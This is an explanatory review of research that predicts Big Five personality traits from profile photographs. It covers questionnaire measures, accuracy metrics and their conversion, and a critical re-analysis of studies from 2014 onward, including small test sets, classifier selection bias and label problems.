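# Predicting Big Five personality from profile photographs: methods, accuracy against human raters, and validity

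## What is predicted and how accuracy is measured

A machine learning model receives one or more pictures that show a person, or that the person has posted, and estimates the person's score on each of the Big Five, the set of traits that psychologists most often use to describe personality. Researchers judge the model by how closely its estimates match the questionnaire scores of many people.

An early study, in 2014, used pictures from Facebook. By 2020 researchers were training neural networks, models that learn image features from examples, on cropped faces. Published accuracies are reported in several units and are based on very different kinds of picture, so two results that look similar can mean quite different things.

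### The Big Five and its questionnaires

In Big Five research, a trait is a fairly stable habit of thought, feeling and behaviour. *First Impressions* (Jacques Junior, Güçlütürk and colleagues, 2018), a survey of computer-vision research on personality, defines each of the five traits by a contrast. Open people are imaginative, curious and creative rather than shallow, and conscientious people are organised and reliable rather than careless. Extraverts are talkative, assertive and active, while introverts are silent and reserved. Agreeable people are kind, trusting and warm rather than hostile or selfish. Neuroticism covers anxiety and moodiness, and its opposite is emotional stability. Some studies reverse the sign and report emotional stability instead.

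Two of the labels mislead people outside the field. Soto and John, in *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*, note that "neurotic" still sounds like a diagnosis, and that non-psychologists often take openness to mean sociability, which is part of extraversion. All five traits are matters of degree, and most people score near the middle, which matters a great deal when researchers sort them into "high" and "low".

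*BFI-10 English Items*, a one-page questionnaire from the German social-science institute GESIS, opens with "I see myself as someone who …" and gives ten endings, among them "is outgoing, sociable" and "is reserved". The respondent rates each on a five-step scale from strongly agree to strongly disagree. Those two items make up the extraversion score, with "is reserved" counting in reverse. The form has only two items per trait, and *The 10-Item Big Five Inventory*, which provides German population norms for it, describes it as meant for research under extreme time constraints. The original Big Five Inventory has 44 short phrases and takes five to ten minutes. *Assessing the Big Five personality traits using real-life static facial images* (Kachur, Osin and colleagues, 2020) used 75 items, fifteen for each trait, for its face network.

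Short questionnaires tend to be noisier, and this noise limits how closely any model's predictions can match the scores. A scale's reliability is the share of variation in its scores that is not random error. If the reliability is 0.7, even a perfect measure of the underlying trait would correlate only about 0.84 (the square root of 0.7) with the scores. Some papers therefore also report a corrected correlation, which is the observed correlation divided by the square root of the reliability. For conscientiousness in men, the correction raises Kachur and colleagues' result from 0.36 to 0.39. The corrected figure estimates how well a model predicts the trait itself rather than the questionnaire score, so it should not be compared with other studies' uncorrected figures.

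Self-report is the usual standard partly because it is practical. Training a model takes thousands of labelled examples, and thousands of people will answer an online questionnaire in return for a free personality report. Collecting ratings from four friends of each person would be far harder. A better reason is that nobody else has seen the person in every situation or has access to their thoughts and feelings.

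That access does not make people good judges of everything about themselves. In *Who Knows What About a Person*, Vazire (2010) had 165 volunteers rate themselves and be rated by four friends and up to four strangers. To check the ratings against behaviour, the volunteers also took an IQ test, joined a leaderless group discussion and gave a speech under stress. *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2010) reports that people judged their own anxiety better than others did, while friends were more accurate about intelligence and creativity. Strangers judged extraversion as well as friends or the volunteers themselves did. Vazire's explanation is that anxiety is easy to hide from others, whereas people have too much at stake in their own intelligence to judge it soberly.

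*An Other Perspective on Personality* (Connelly and Ones, 2010) pooled 263 samples covering 44,178 people. On average, the correlation between one family member's rating and the person's self-rating ranged from 0.37 for agreeableness to 0.48 for extraversion. That agreement is substantial, but it leaves a lot of room for error in either rating. Ratings by others predicted academic achievement and job performance substantially better than self-ratings did. This matters for hiring, because a model trained to reproduce self-ratings is trained on the weaker of the two predictors.

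Factors that have little to do with the trait can also affect people's answers. *Myths and realities*, a 2026 article on self-report assessments, distinguishes deliberate impression management from self-deception, an unintended bias in one's own favour. Respondents may also tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire proposes. Soto and John point out that the openness scale of the original inventory is especially vulnerable to this tendency, because agreement raises the score on eight of its ten items.

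A correlation with self-report measures agreement with how people describe themselves. If a photograph revealed a trait that someone does not admit on the questionnaire, the model's correct guess would count as an error. Conversely, someone who likes to be thought outgoing may describe themselves that way and also post a party photograph. The model's prediction would then count as accurate, even though it may only reflect how that person presents themselves.

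### Attributed personality, and the kind of picture

Other researchers train models to predict the traits that observers ascribe to a person after seeing a picture or video. Computer scientists usually call this apparent personality; it is called attributed personality here. Jacques Junior and colleagues express behaviour as a function of the person and the situation, B = f(P, S), and attributed personality as a function of the person, the situation and the observer, A = f(P, S, O). Researchers average the ratings of several annotators and score the model by how close its predictions are to that average. They do not expect the model to recover the person's actual personality.

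A high score for predicting annotators' impressions is no evidence that a model can predict questionnaire answers, although studies of both often use the same trait names and similar networks. If annotators agree that smiling people are extraverted, a model can score well by detecting smiles, whether or not people who smile in pictures describe themselves as extraverted. It will also reproduce any prejudice the annotators share.

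Studies differ as much in the pictures they use as in the targets they predict. In a standardised photograph, the researcher fixes the expression, posture, lighting and distance, has the person look straight at the camera, and excludes glasses, jewellery and make-up, so the differences between people's photographs are mostly in the face itself. With a profile picture, the person decides nearly all of this, including which picture to post. Kachur and colleagues call a participant's chosen photograph a "holistic behavioural act", which may carry cues in its lighting, hairstyle, head angle and picture quality.

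Predicting personality from photographs that people choose themselves shows that those photographs carry information about personality, but not that the shape of the face does, which is the much older and more contentious claim of physiognomy. Cropping the image to the face removes the background and other people but leaves the camera angle, lighting and expression. Many studies use photographs that are neither freely chosen nor fully standardized. Kachur and colleagues, for example, had volunteers supply their own photographs but instructed them to look into the camera with a neutral expression and no make-up. The researchers concede that they cannot separate the remaining cues from facial features.

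### Training, testing and the measures in use

A model contains adjustable numbers, often millions in a neural network. During training, an algorithm compares the model's output for each picture with the pictured person's questionnaire score and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. A model with enough of these numbers can fit the peculiarities of its training examples, or memorise them, so its accuracy on those examples is weak evidence of how well it will predict scores for new people.

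Researchers measure accuracy with a held-out test, in which they build the model without some of the people and then test it only on them. Kachur and colleagues trained on 90% of their respondents and tested on the remaining 1,245. In smaller studies, researchers often repeat the split so that each person is in the test set once and in the training set every other time. All photographs of one person have to go in the same set, because otherwise the model can do well on a test photograph by recognising the person from a training photograph.

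The most common measure of accuracy is the correlation, r. To compute it, researchers convert the predicted and questionnaire scores to standard deviations from their respective averages, multiply the two scores for each person, and average the products. An r of 1 means a perfect linear relation, and 0 means no linear relation. The square of r is the share of the variance in questionnaire scores that the predictions explain. Because the scores are standardised, r is the same whether or not the predictions are all too high or too bunched together, so some papers also report the average size of the error. The baseline for this error is the result of guessing the average for everyone, which gives an average error of about 0.8 standard deviations if scores are normally distributed.

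Other researchers divide the trait into two classes and report the percentage of people the model classifies correctly. Under a median split, the upper half of the sample counts as high and the lower half as low. Under a quartile split, the researchers compare the top quarter with the bottom quarter and drop everyone in between. Random guessing is 50% accurate in both designs.

Percentage accuracy depends on the cut-off between a "high" and a "low" prediction. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a single cut-off. The curve plots, for every possible cut-off, the share of positive cases (such as people in the high group) that the model correctly identifies against the share of negative cases that it wrongly labels positive. The area under the curve equals the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random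 guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

### Converting between correlation and percentage accuracy

One conversion makes most of these results comparable. Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, asked how often two randomly chosen people who differ on one measure will stand in the same order on another. If the two scores jointly follow a normal distribution, the answer is

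1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019), in *Common language effect size for correlations*, show that for a positive correlation this is also the chance that someone above average on one measure is above average on the other. The same percentage is therefore the accuracy under a median split, provided the researcher also cuts the model's predictions at their middle.

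The arcsine comes from geometry. If points form a round, bell-shaped cloud, their positions along two lines that cross at an angle whose cosine is r behave exactly like two standardised scores with correlation r. A point's two positions have opposite signs only when it lies in one of two opposite wedges, each as wide as that angle. At r = 0 the wedges fill half the plane, so the signs agree 50% of the time, and the wedges narrow as r rises. Differences between two people's scores have the same correlation as the scores themselves, so the same percentage applies to ordering pairs of people.

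The worked figures below, including those in the table, are this reference's own calculations. For r = 0.24, roughly the average that Kachur and colleagues obtained, the arcsine is 0.242; dividing by π gives 0.077, and adding one half gives 0.577. The model therefore puts two random people in the right order about 58% of the time, the figure Kachur and colleagues also give, compared with 50% by chance. The square of 0.24 is 0.058, so the predictions explain about 6% of the variance. East Carolina University's teaching note *CL* applies the same formula to the heights of fathers and sons. These correlate at 0.40, so the taller of two fathers has the taller son 63% of the time.

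A quartile split raises the accuracy percentage without any change in the model, because it discards the middle half of the sample, where people are hardest to classify. With r = 0.2, accuracy is about 56% under a median split and about 60% under a quartile split. People in the upper half of a normal distribution average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, while those in the upper quarter average 1.27, so their predictions also tend to fall further from the cut-off. AUC also rises, from about 0.59 to about 0.64 at r = 0.2.

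| Correlation r | Variance explained | Accuracy, median split (also: random pairs in the right order) | Accuracy, quartile split | AUC, median split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1% | 53% | 55% | 0.55 |
| 0.20 | 4% | 56% | 60% | 0.59 |
| 0.24 | 6% | 58% | 62% | 0.61 |
| 0.30 | 9% | 60% | 65% | 0.64 |
| 0.40 | 16% | 63% | 71% | 0.68 |

A median-split accuracy p corresponds to a correlation of r = sin(π(p − 1/2)), so 60% accuracy corresponds to r = 0.31. Under a quartile split, which excludes the middle half of people, 60% accuracy corresponds to only about r = 0.20, less than half as much explained variance. The higher accuracy that a quartile split gives is also unavailable when the model is applied to new people, because only the questionnaire would show which of them to exclude.

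These conversions are approximate because real trait scores are not perfectly normal and a classifier trained only on people with extreme scores may differ from one trained on everyone. In small studies, sampling error is a bigger concern than these approximations. With 100 people in the test, an observed correlation of 0.2 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.38, which corresponds to accuracy of 50% to 62% under a median split. With 1,245 people, the interval is only 0.15 to 0.25.

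## The 2014 study: visual words from 100 Facebook pictures

*Automatic Personality and Interaction Style Recognition from Facebook Profile Pictures* (Celli, Bruni and Lepri, 2014) used a technique that computer scientists had developed for finding objects in films and photographs. The researchers recruited 112 Facebook users, mostly friends or friends of friends, which they thought would give them better control over the data. They collected the users' profile pictures through Facebook's programming interface and removed everyone who had left a questionnaire unfinished, which left about 100 people.

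The volunteers took the BFI-10, a questionnaire with two items per trait. It takes about a minute, according to *A Short Scale for Assessing the Big Five Dimensions of Personality* (Rammstedt, Kemper and colleagues, 2013). They also took a 32-item test of interaction style, which scores people on dominance and on affect, or warmth towards others. Celli and colleagues tried to predict all seven of each person's scores from the pictures.

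### SIFT descriptors

The method counts how often certain small patterns occur in a picture. It first describes each small patch in numbers using the SIFT descriptor, which Lowe designed for recognising the same object in different photographs (*Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints*, 2004).

SIFT starts by measuring how brightness changes at each point. It subtracts the left neighbour's brightness from the right neighbour's to get dx, and does the same with the neighbours above and below to get dy. The strength of the change is √(dx² + dy²), and its direction is the angle whose tangent is dy/dx. If the left neighbour has a brightness of 100, the right neighbour 130, and the other two are equal, the change has a strength of 30 and points to the right.

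The program then divides the patch into a 4 × 4 grid of subregions. In each subregion, it adds up the strengths separately for each of eight directions, such as right, up and the diagonal between them. This gives 128 numbers, eight for each of the 16 subregions.

Finally, the program rescales the vector of 128 numbers to length one. The resulting descriptor is insensitive to simple changes in lighting. Adding 20 to every brightness value doesn't change the differences between them, and doubling every value doubles the differences, which the rescaling cancels. Small shifts also have little effect, because an edge that moves slightly within its subregion still counts towards the same number.

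These properties help a program recognise a cup under different lighting. They are less obviously helpful for predicting personality, because the descriptor removes much of the difference between bright and gloomy pictures, and a person's preference for one or the other might be informative.

### From descriptors to visual words

A picture yields many descriptors, and almost no two are identical, so the program has to sort them into a limited number of types before it can count them. It usually does this with k-means clustering, which starts with a chosen number of provisional centres. The program assigns every descriptor to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its descriptors, and repeats these two steps until the centres barely move. Each final centre is a "visual word", and together they form the visual vocabulary. For a new picture, the program replaces each descriptor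 with the nearest word and counts how often each word occurs.

A toy example with four words shows the procedure. Suppose that a descriptor has only two numbers, the strength of left-to-right changes in brightness and the strength of up-and-down changes, and that clustering has produced these words:

- A, at (1, 0), an upright edge such as a door frame
- B, at (0, 1), a level edge such as a tabletop
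- C, at (0.7, 0.7), a patch with strong changes both ways, such as curly hair
- D, at (0, 0), a flat patch such as a clear sky

A patch with the descriptor (0.9, 0.2) lies 0.22 from A, 0.54 from C, 0.92 from D and 1.20 from B, so it counts as an A. If a picture has eight patches, with three nearest to A, one to B, none to C and four to D, its histogram is (3, 1, 0, 4). Rearranging the patches would not change the histogram. A second picture, with more hair and less sky, might have the histogram (1, 2, 4, 1).

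A classifier uses only these counts. One common type, logistic regression, multiplies each word's share of the patches by a weight and adds the results. Suppose training on labelled pictures produces the weights −1, 0, 2 and −0.5 for extraversion. The first picture then scores −0.625 and the second 0.81. The logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns these scores into probabilities of 35% and 69%, so the model classes the first person as introverted and the second as extraverted.

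The analogy with words comes from text search. In *Video Google* (2003), Sivic and Zisserman wanted to search a film for an object as quickly as a search engine finds web pages containing a given term. They built a vocabulary of about 16,000 visual words and used it to search *Run Lola Run* and *Groundhog Day* for objects that a user outlined in one frame. Counting words discards the layout of the picture, so they then ranked frames higher if the matching patches were arranged similarly.

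A year later, Csurka, Dance and colleagues, in *Visual Categorization with Bags of Keypoints*, used the counts to sort 1,776 photographs into seven classes, including faces, trees, cars and bicycles. With 1,000 visual words and a simple classifier, their accuracy ranged from 44% for buildings to 80% for trees, compared with about 14% for random guessing. Local patterns can reveal a bicycle because it has visible parts, such as spokes and a frame, but conscientiousness has no such parts. Visual words can help predict it only if conscientious people tend to post pictures with different patterns, perhaps because they dress, pose or choose backgrounds differently.

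Celli and colleagues sampled SIFT descriptors in steps across each profile picture and turned them into a histogram with 4,096 entries. They used VSEM, which Bruni, Uijlings and colleagues (2013) wrote mainly for researchers who wanted to add visual information to computer models of word meaning.

The researchers then used singular value decomposition to reduce the 4,096 entries to about 90. This technique finds combinations of words whose counts rise and fall together across the pictures, and keeps the combinations that account for most of the variation. In the toy example, if the number of Cs were always proportional to the number of Bs, a single number could replace both counts without losing information.

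With 90 numbers per picture and only about 60 pictures to learn from, a linear classifier can almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. Therefore, only the held-out test can count as evidence.

### Seven tasks and six classifiers

Celli and colleagues divided each of the seven scores into two classes, using what they describe as a median split. They trained six kinds of classifier on 60% of the pictures and tested them on the other 40%. Four were logistic regression; naive Bayes, which treats each feature as separate evidence for a class; a support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest gap on either side; and nearest neighbours, which copies the labels of the most similar training pictures. The other two, a decision tree and a rule learner, build chains of simple rules.

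For each task, the researchers report the result of one classifier. Accuracy was 61.5% for extraversion, 60.8% for emotional stability, 66.6% for agreeableness, 75% for conscientiousness and 74.5% for openness. For interaction style, it was 65% for dominance and 62.5% for affect. The researchers conclude that profile pictures "convey a lot of information about a user", though they call the experiment a pilot and the results preliminary.

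The study's main measure for these results is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of people assigned to a class who belong to it) and recall (the share of the class's members who are assigned to it). The F1 scores lie between 0.61 and 0.73, against a baseline of 0.33 to 0.40 for putting everyone in the same class. That baseline is too easy to beat. When the two classes are equal in size, putting everyone in one class scores about 0.67 on that class and 0 on the other, or 0.33 on average, while tossing a coin for each person scores about 0.5.

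To find what the correctly classified pictures had in common, the researchers clustered them and inspected the clusters by eye. Extraverted and emotionally stable people tended to be smiling and with other people, while introverts tended to appear alone. Neurotic people had close-ups of their faces or pictures with no people in them. Disagreeable people had pictures with few colours, and people low in openness had pictures with strong spots of light and sometimes darkened figures. People high in affect tended to smile, and dominant people had bright, eye-catching or attractive pictures. Conscientiousness seemed to be related to where the person was looking.

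Several of these patterns are plausible, but the procedure was almost certain to produce some. The researchers left out the wrongly classified pictures, which removed many of the counterexamples. If the model classified every group photograph as an extravert's, for example, all the introverts' group photographs would be excluded as errors, and every remaining group photograph would belong to an extravert. The researchers also chose which similarities to describe after seeing the pictures. The patterns are best treated as hypotheses to test on a larger sample.

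### How much of the accuracy could be chance

The test set was 40 people, 40% of the 100. Guessing by coin toss would be right 50% of the time on average, with a standard error of √(0.25/40), or about 8 percentage points. The results of 61.5% and 60.8% are less than one and a half standard errors above chance, and guessing would do at least as well roughly one time in ten. Agreeableness, at 66.6%, is about two standard errors above chance.

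Choosing the best of six classifiers for each trait weakens these results further. If six people each tossed coins to classify the same 40 pictures, the luckiest would be right about 60% of the time on average. The gain from choosing the best is probably smaller for the classifiers, because they use the same features and will often make the same mistakes. Readers cannot tell how much smaller, since the paper omits the other five results for each trait.

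Boulesteix and Strobl (2009), in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, measured this effect on medical data. They took gene measurements from studies of colon and prostate cancer, shuffled the diagnoses so that the genes could no longer predict them, and ran 124 variants of ten common classification methods. In a typical shuffle, the best variant had an error rate of only 31% on the colon data and 41% on the prostate data. These figures don't show how large the bias is in the Facebook study, which tried only six classifiers, but the cause is the same. Researchers can avoid the bias by choosing the classifier with the training data alone and using the test data once, or at least report the results of every classifier they tried.

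The test sets probably had far fewer than 40 pictures. With 40, 24 correct answers would give an accuracy of 60% and 25 would give 62.5%, so the reported 61.5% and 60.8% would be impossible. The results table also lists a number of "instances" for each task, from 57 for emotional stability down to 9 for conscientiousness. The paper does not fully explain these numbers, but they are consistent with the accuracies if they count all the pictures used in a task, for both training and testing. For example, 40% of 33 instances is about 13 test pictures, and 8 correct out of 13 is 61.5%. The other tasks also fit, with a slight mismatch for openness.

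| Score | Chosen classifier | Accuracy | Instances | Likely test result | Average for the best of six coin-tossers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Naive Bayes | 61.5% | 33 | 8 of 13 | 67% |
| Emotional stability | Rule learner | 60.8% | 57 | 14 of 23 | 63% |
| Agreeableness | Support vector machine | 66.6% | 30 | 8 of 12 | 68% |
| Conscientiousness | Support vector machine | 75% | 9 | 3 of 4 | 80% |
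| Openness | Nearest neighbours | 74.5% | 11 | about 3 of 4 | 80% |
| Dominance | Logistic regression | 65% | 51 | 13 of 20 | 64% |
| Affect | Logistic regression | 62.5% | 21 | 5 of 8 | 72% |

On this reading, the two most impressive figures, for conscientiousness and openness, each come from training on five to seven pictures and testing on about four. Guessing by coin toss would get at least three out of four right 31% of the time. Celli and colleagues say that these two traits have few instances and need larger experiments.

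Six of the seven accuracies are below the average for the best of six people guessing by coin toss, and the seventh, for dominance, is one point above it. Combining the tasks gives a fairer overall test, because seven weak results in the same direction can add up to a strong one. The total is about 54 correct out of 84, or 64%. One person tossing coins would do that well less than 1% of the time, so this would be real evidence if the study had not selected the best of six classifiers for each task. But if six people tossed coins for each task and only the best result counted, the total would average about 56. How far the study beats chance therefore depends on how similar the six classifiers' answers were.

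The small numbers of instances are odd, because a median split of 100 people should put about 50 in each class however conscientious or imaginative they are. The researchers explain the numbers by saying that few of their volunteers were unconscientious or unimaginative. They may have cut the scale at a fixed point and then dropped people from the larger class until the two were about equal. Nine instances would then be five people in one class and four in the other, which agrees with the baseline they report for conscientiousness. The short questionnaire may also have contributed, since two items with five steps each allow only nine different scores. Many people will have had the same score, and no cut could have separated them.

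Leaving aside conscientiousness and openness, the researchers find agreeableness and extraversion the easiest traits to predict and emotional stability the hardest. They note that this agrees with earlier findings on human judges. But if the test sets were as small as they seem, one more correct prediction would have raised the accuracy for emotional stability from 60.8% to 65.2%, above that for extraversion.

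Small test sets have also made accuracy estimates unreliable in brain imaging. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, examined studies that predict diagnoses and mental states from brain scans, typically with fewer than 100 observations. He found that measured accuracy with about 100 observations is often 10 percentage points too high or too low. In a public competition to predict schizophrenia, organisers scored each entry on two test sets, of 30 and 28 people, and the two scores commonly differed by around 15 points. Varoquaux also found that small studies tend to report higher accuracy than large ones. He suggests that this is partly because journals favour positive results, and a small study needs a large measured effect, often due partly to chance, to count as positive.

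A study needs about 150 test pictures to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true accuracy of 60% from guessing, using a one-sided test at the usual 5% threshold. If the true accuracy is 56%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2, it needs around 400. The Facebook study could have detected only a very strong link between pictures and personality.

### Unusual volunteers and unnamed features

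Even a reliable result from this sample might not have applied to Facebook users in general. Celli and colleagues compared their volunteers' trait scores with those of about 100,000 people from myPersonality, a database of Facebook users who had taken personality tests through an app. The averages differed on all five traits, with absolute t values between 5.1 and 12.6. For a sample of about 100, these values correspond to large differences of roughly 0.5 to 1.3 standard deviations.

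Some of the gap may come from the questionnaires, since two questionnaires can give different averages for the same people. *What your Facebook Profile Picture Reveals about your Personality* (Segalin, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017), which used the same database, reports that the database's users had answered items from the International Personality Item Pool, whereas the 2014 volunteers took the BFI-10. Still, friends and friends of friends of three researchers are likely to resemble one another in age, education and taste in photographs, and a model could learn habits peculiar to that circle.

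The method also makes it hard to tell what a model has learned. Csurka and colleagues had warned that visual words need not have a repeatable meaning such as "eyes" or "car wheels". A word is the centre of a cluster of brightness patterns, and the same pattern may occur in an eyebrow, a shirt collar and the edge of a table. Singular value decomposition then blends thousands of these words into each of the 90 numbers given to the classifier. Celli and colleagues acknowledge that their features are unsuitable for interpretation and that VSEM offers no way to trace them back.

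The researchers noticed smiles, company and gaze in the pictures, but the classifiers may have responded to something else. For example, the researchers also noticed a lack of colour, which the classifier for agreeableness cannot have used directly. As the paper describes them, SIFT descriptors consist of 128 numbers that record changes in brightness and contain no colour.

Visual words did not do well on a larger sample either. Segalin and colleagues, including two of the three 2014 researchers, tried a version of them on a collection of 11,736 profile pictures. Accuracy with these features alone was 54% for every trait, even under the easier quartile split.

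## Larger collections of profile and posted pictures

A sample of 100 people is too small to reveal a weak link between pictures and personality, so researchers have obtained larger samples in two ways. In *Analyzing Personality through Social Media Profile Picture Choice*, Liu, Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues (2016) collected the profile pictures of 66,502 Twitter users and used a computer model to estimate the users' traits from their tweets. Segalin and colleagues used the 11,736 Facebook profile pictures from myPersonality, which come with questionnaire scores. This sample is smaller, but the questionnaires measure traits better than the estimates from tweets do.

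Few studies have questionnaire scores for so many people. *Cross-platform and cross-interaction study of user personality based on images* (Samani, Guntuku and colleagues, 2018) lists earlier studies of this kind. Apart from the Facebook study, the only one with scores for more than 1,000 people was by Wei and colleagues, who studied 3,162 users of the Chinese network Weibo.

### Aesthetic features

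Both large studies used aesthetic features, which are measurable photographic properties such as colour, sharpness, composition and texture. Unlike visual words, these features have names, so a researcher can read a result such as "extraverts' pictures contain more red" directly from a table.

Most colour features are based on each pixel's hue, saturation and value. Hue is the position on a colour wheel, with red at 0 degrees and yellow at 60. Saturation is the vividness of the colour, and value is its brightness. If a pixel has a red level of 200 and green and blue levels of 100, on a scale from 0 to 255, its value is the highest level divided by 255, or 0.78. Its saturation is the difference between the highest and lowest levels divided by the highest, or 0.5. A program averages these numbers over the picture and can also record how much they vary, or what share of the pixels is brown or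 pink.

Some researchers turn colour into a measure of emotion. Branz, Brockmann and Hinze (2020), in *Red Is Open-Minded, Blue Is Conscientious*, used formulas from an experiment on people's reactions to colours:

pleasure = 0.69 × brightness + 0.22 × saturation

arousal = −0.31 × brightness + 0.60 × saturation

A pale, bright picture therefore scores high on pleasure and low on arousal. The formulas don't account for what the picture shows, so a bright photograph of a funeral would also score high on pleasure.

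Composition features are cruder than their names suggest. Under the rule of thirds, a photographer divides the frame into a 3 × 3 grid and places the subject on the grid lines rather than in the exact centre. Segalin and colleagues' "rule of thirds" feature is the average saturation or brightness of the grid's central rectangle, so a red jumper there could raise the saturation value however the photo was composed. Their "level of detail" is the number of regions a program finds when it divides the picture into patches of similar colour. Several texture features count how often a pixel of one brightness lies next to a pixel of another, which distinguishes a smooth wall from a patterned shirt.

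### Twitter pictures and traits estimated from tweets

Liu and colleagues measured 85 features of each profile picture. Of these, 54 describe colour and composition. The others record the number of faces, the person's apparent age, gender and race, the size and angle of the face, glasses, and facial expression. Two commercial programs, Face++ and EmoVu, supplied the face features. Face++ found a face in only 55% of the pictures, and EmoVu detected an expression in 39%.

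The researchers then correlated each feature with each trait, controlling for gender and for age, which another model had estimated from the tweets. Controlling for gender matters because women smiled more in their pictures (r = 0.23) and the sexes differ in some traits.

| Feature of the picture | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
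| No face | 0.06 | −0.12 | −0.11 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
| Exactly one face | −0.02 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | −0.06 |
| Several faces | −0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.05 | −0.03 |
| Size of the face in the frame | 0.04 | −0.04 | −0.10 | −0.04 | 0.06 |
| Smiling | −0.09 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.15 | −0.10 |

The strongest of these correlations, between smiling and conscientiousness, explains under 4% of the variance. Users with high openness scores tended to post something other than a face, and their pictures were sharper and had more contrast. Extraverts had the most colourful pictures. Agreeable users' pictures were also bright and colourful, but blurred and cluttered. Neurotic users had plainer, less colourful pictures, and their faces showed little emotion, positive or negative. Liu and colleagues suggest that this reflects a social norm against looking sad or angry in a profile picture.

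Many of the correlations for facial expression reflect a single finding. EmoVu's scores for joy and positive mood correlate at 0.98, and both rise when Face++ detects a smile, so a trait that correlates with one of these measures will tend to correlate with the other two.

Liu and colleagues predicted the traits using a linear regression that penalized large weights, and tested it on held-out users. The predictions correlated with the tweet-based scores at 0.15 to 0.19. The five features describing the type of picture, such as whether it contains a face, did best as a group, with correlations of 0.08 to 0.12. Much of what the model could predict therefore came from whether users showed their face.

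### When the labels are themselves predictions

The model that supplied the trait scores was trained on the posts of about 70,000 Facebook users who had taken a personality test. It estimated each trait from the words, short phrases and topics associated with it. On Facebook, its estimates correlated with questionnaire scores at more than 0.3. Liu and colleagues checked its estimates for Twitter on 254 users who had answered a questionnaire and posted at least 50 tweets, and the correlations were only 0.15 to 0.22.

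The estimates also separated the traits poorly. Openness measured by questionnaire correlated at 0.19 with openness estimated from tweets, and just as strongly, at −0.19, with estimated agreeableness. A picture feature that seems related to one trait may therefore be related to another instead.

Random errors in the labels would only weaken the correlations with pictures, and a large sample could compensate for that. The errors here can't be merely random. If a picture were related to the tweet-based score only through the questionnaire score, then

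r(picture, tweets) = r(picture, questionnaire) × r(questionnaire, tweets)

For extraversion, the correlation between the picture-based predictions and questionnaire scores would have to be 0.180 divided by 0.187, or 0.96. The third column of figures below gives the result of the same calculation for every trait. The last column shows what Liu and colleagues found when they trained and tested a model on 429 users with questionnaire scores.

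| Trait | Tweets with questionnaire | Pictures with tweets | Pictures with questionnaire, if the errors were random | Pictures with questionnaire, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.193 | 0.162 | 0.84 | 0.19 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.218 | 0.189 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Extraversion | 0.187 | 0.180 | 0.96 | 0.10 |
| Agreeableness | 0.147 | 0.150 | 1.02 (impossible) | 0.05 (not significant) |
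| Neuroticism | 0.185 | 0.145 | 0.78 | 0.15 |

The first column is uncertain because it comes from only 254 people. But even if the tweet-based scores were as good as they had been on Facebook (0.3), the required correlations would be about 0.5 to 0.6, far above anything in the last column. A model trained on more than 429 people would do better than the last column, but not by enough to reach those correlations.

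So pictures and tweets must share something that the questionnaire does not measure, possibly mood. If the language model treats cheerful words as a sign of conscientiousness, someone who presents themselves cheerfully online will get a high score for conscientiousness and also smile in their profile picture, however disorganised they are. This might explain why smiling was more strongly associated with conscientiousness than with any other trait, which surprised Liu and colleagues.

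Social background is another possibility. Users whom Face++ classed as Black had higher estimated extraversion (0.09) and lower estimated neuroticism (−0.10). The researchers controlled only for age and gender. If groups differ in vocabulary, the language model can give them different scores even if they answer the questionnaire similarly. A picture model can then partly predict those scores from skin colour.

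Liu and colleagues offer a more favourable reading, that tweets may measure people's online personality better than a questionnaire does. The study would then be evidence of how consistent people are across two kinds of online behaviour, which is interesting but different from predicting questionnaire scores.

The results from the 429 questionnaire users do not show which associations were real. Liu and colleagues ran 260 tests on this group and found three correlations significant at the 1% level, when chance alone would produce two or three. But in a sample that size, a correlation has to reach about 0.12 to pass that test, and most of the associations in the large sample were weaker.

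The problem remains with more recent language models. *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Facebook status updates without training them for the task. The models' estimates correlated with self-reported traits at 0.29 on average.

### Facebook pictures with questionnaire scores

The questionnaire scores in Segalin and colleagues' collection avoid this problem. The collection has one profile picture per user, and some of the pictures show drawings, symbols or animals instead of a person. The researchers described each picture with four groups of features.

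The 82 aesthetic features cover colour, composition, texture and the number of faces. The second family adapts the visual words of the 2014 study, using only 20 words but now keeping some of the picture's layout. The program divides the picture into a 4 × 4 grid and counts the words in each of the 16 sectors, so a patch of sky at the top is counted separately from a similar patch at the bottom. It does this at three scales, which gives 3 × 16 × 20 = 960 numbers.

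The third family comes from a convolutional neural network that other researchers had trained to sort 1.3 million photographs into 1,000 classes of object. Segalin and colleagues removed the network's last step, which names the object, and kept the 4,096 numbers computed just before it. These numbers describe the picture's content in general terms, and a separate classifier learns which of them go with a trait.

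The fourth family has 280 features, computed from the bytes of the image file rather than from the visible picture. They are the frequency of each byte value, the file's size, and details of its compression.

No single aesthetic feature correlated strongly with any trait. The highest correlation was 0.09, between the amount of red and extraversion. Extraversion also correlated with pink at 0.08 and with the number of faces at 0.07, and openness correlated with the number of faces at −0.08. These figures are somewhat inflated because they come from comparing the top and bottom quarters of each trait. Leaving out the middle half increases the spread of trait scores by a factor of about 1.36, so a correlation of 0.09 corresponds to roughly 0.07 among all users.

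Segalin and colleagues predicted each trait with a logistic regression on the features that correlated significantly with it. They trained it on 75% of the pictures, tested it on the rest, and averaged the results of ten random splits. With all the feature families combined, accuracy was 56% for extraversion and 55% for the other four traits when they divided people at the mean. With a quartile split, it was 62% for extraversion and 60% for the other four.

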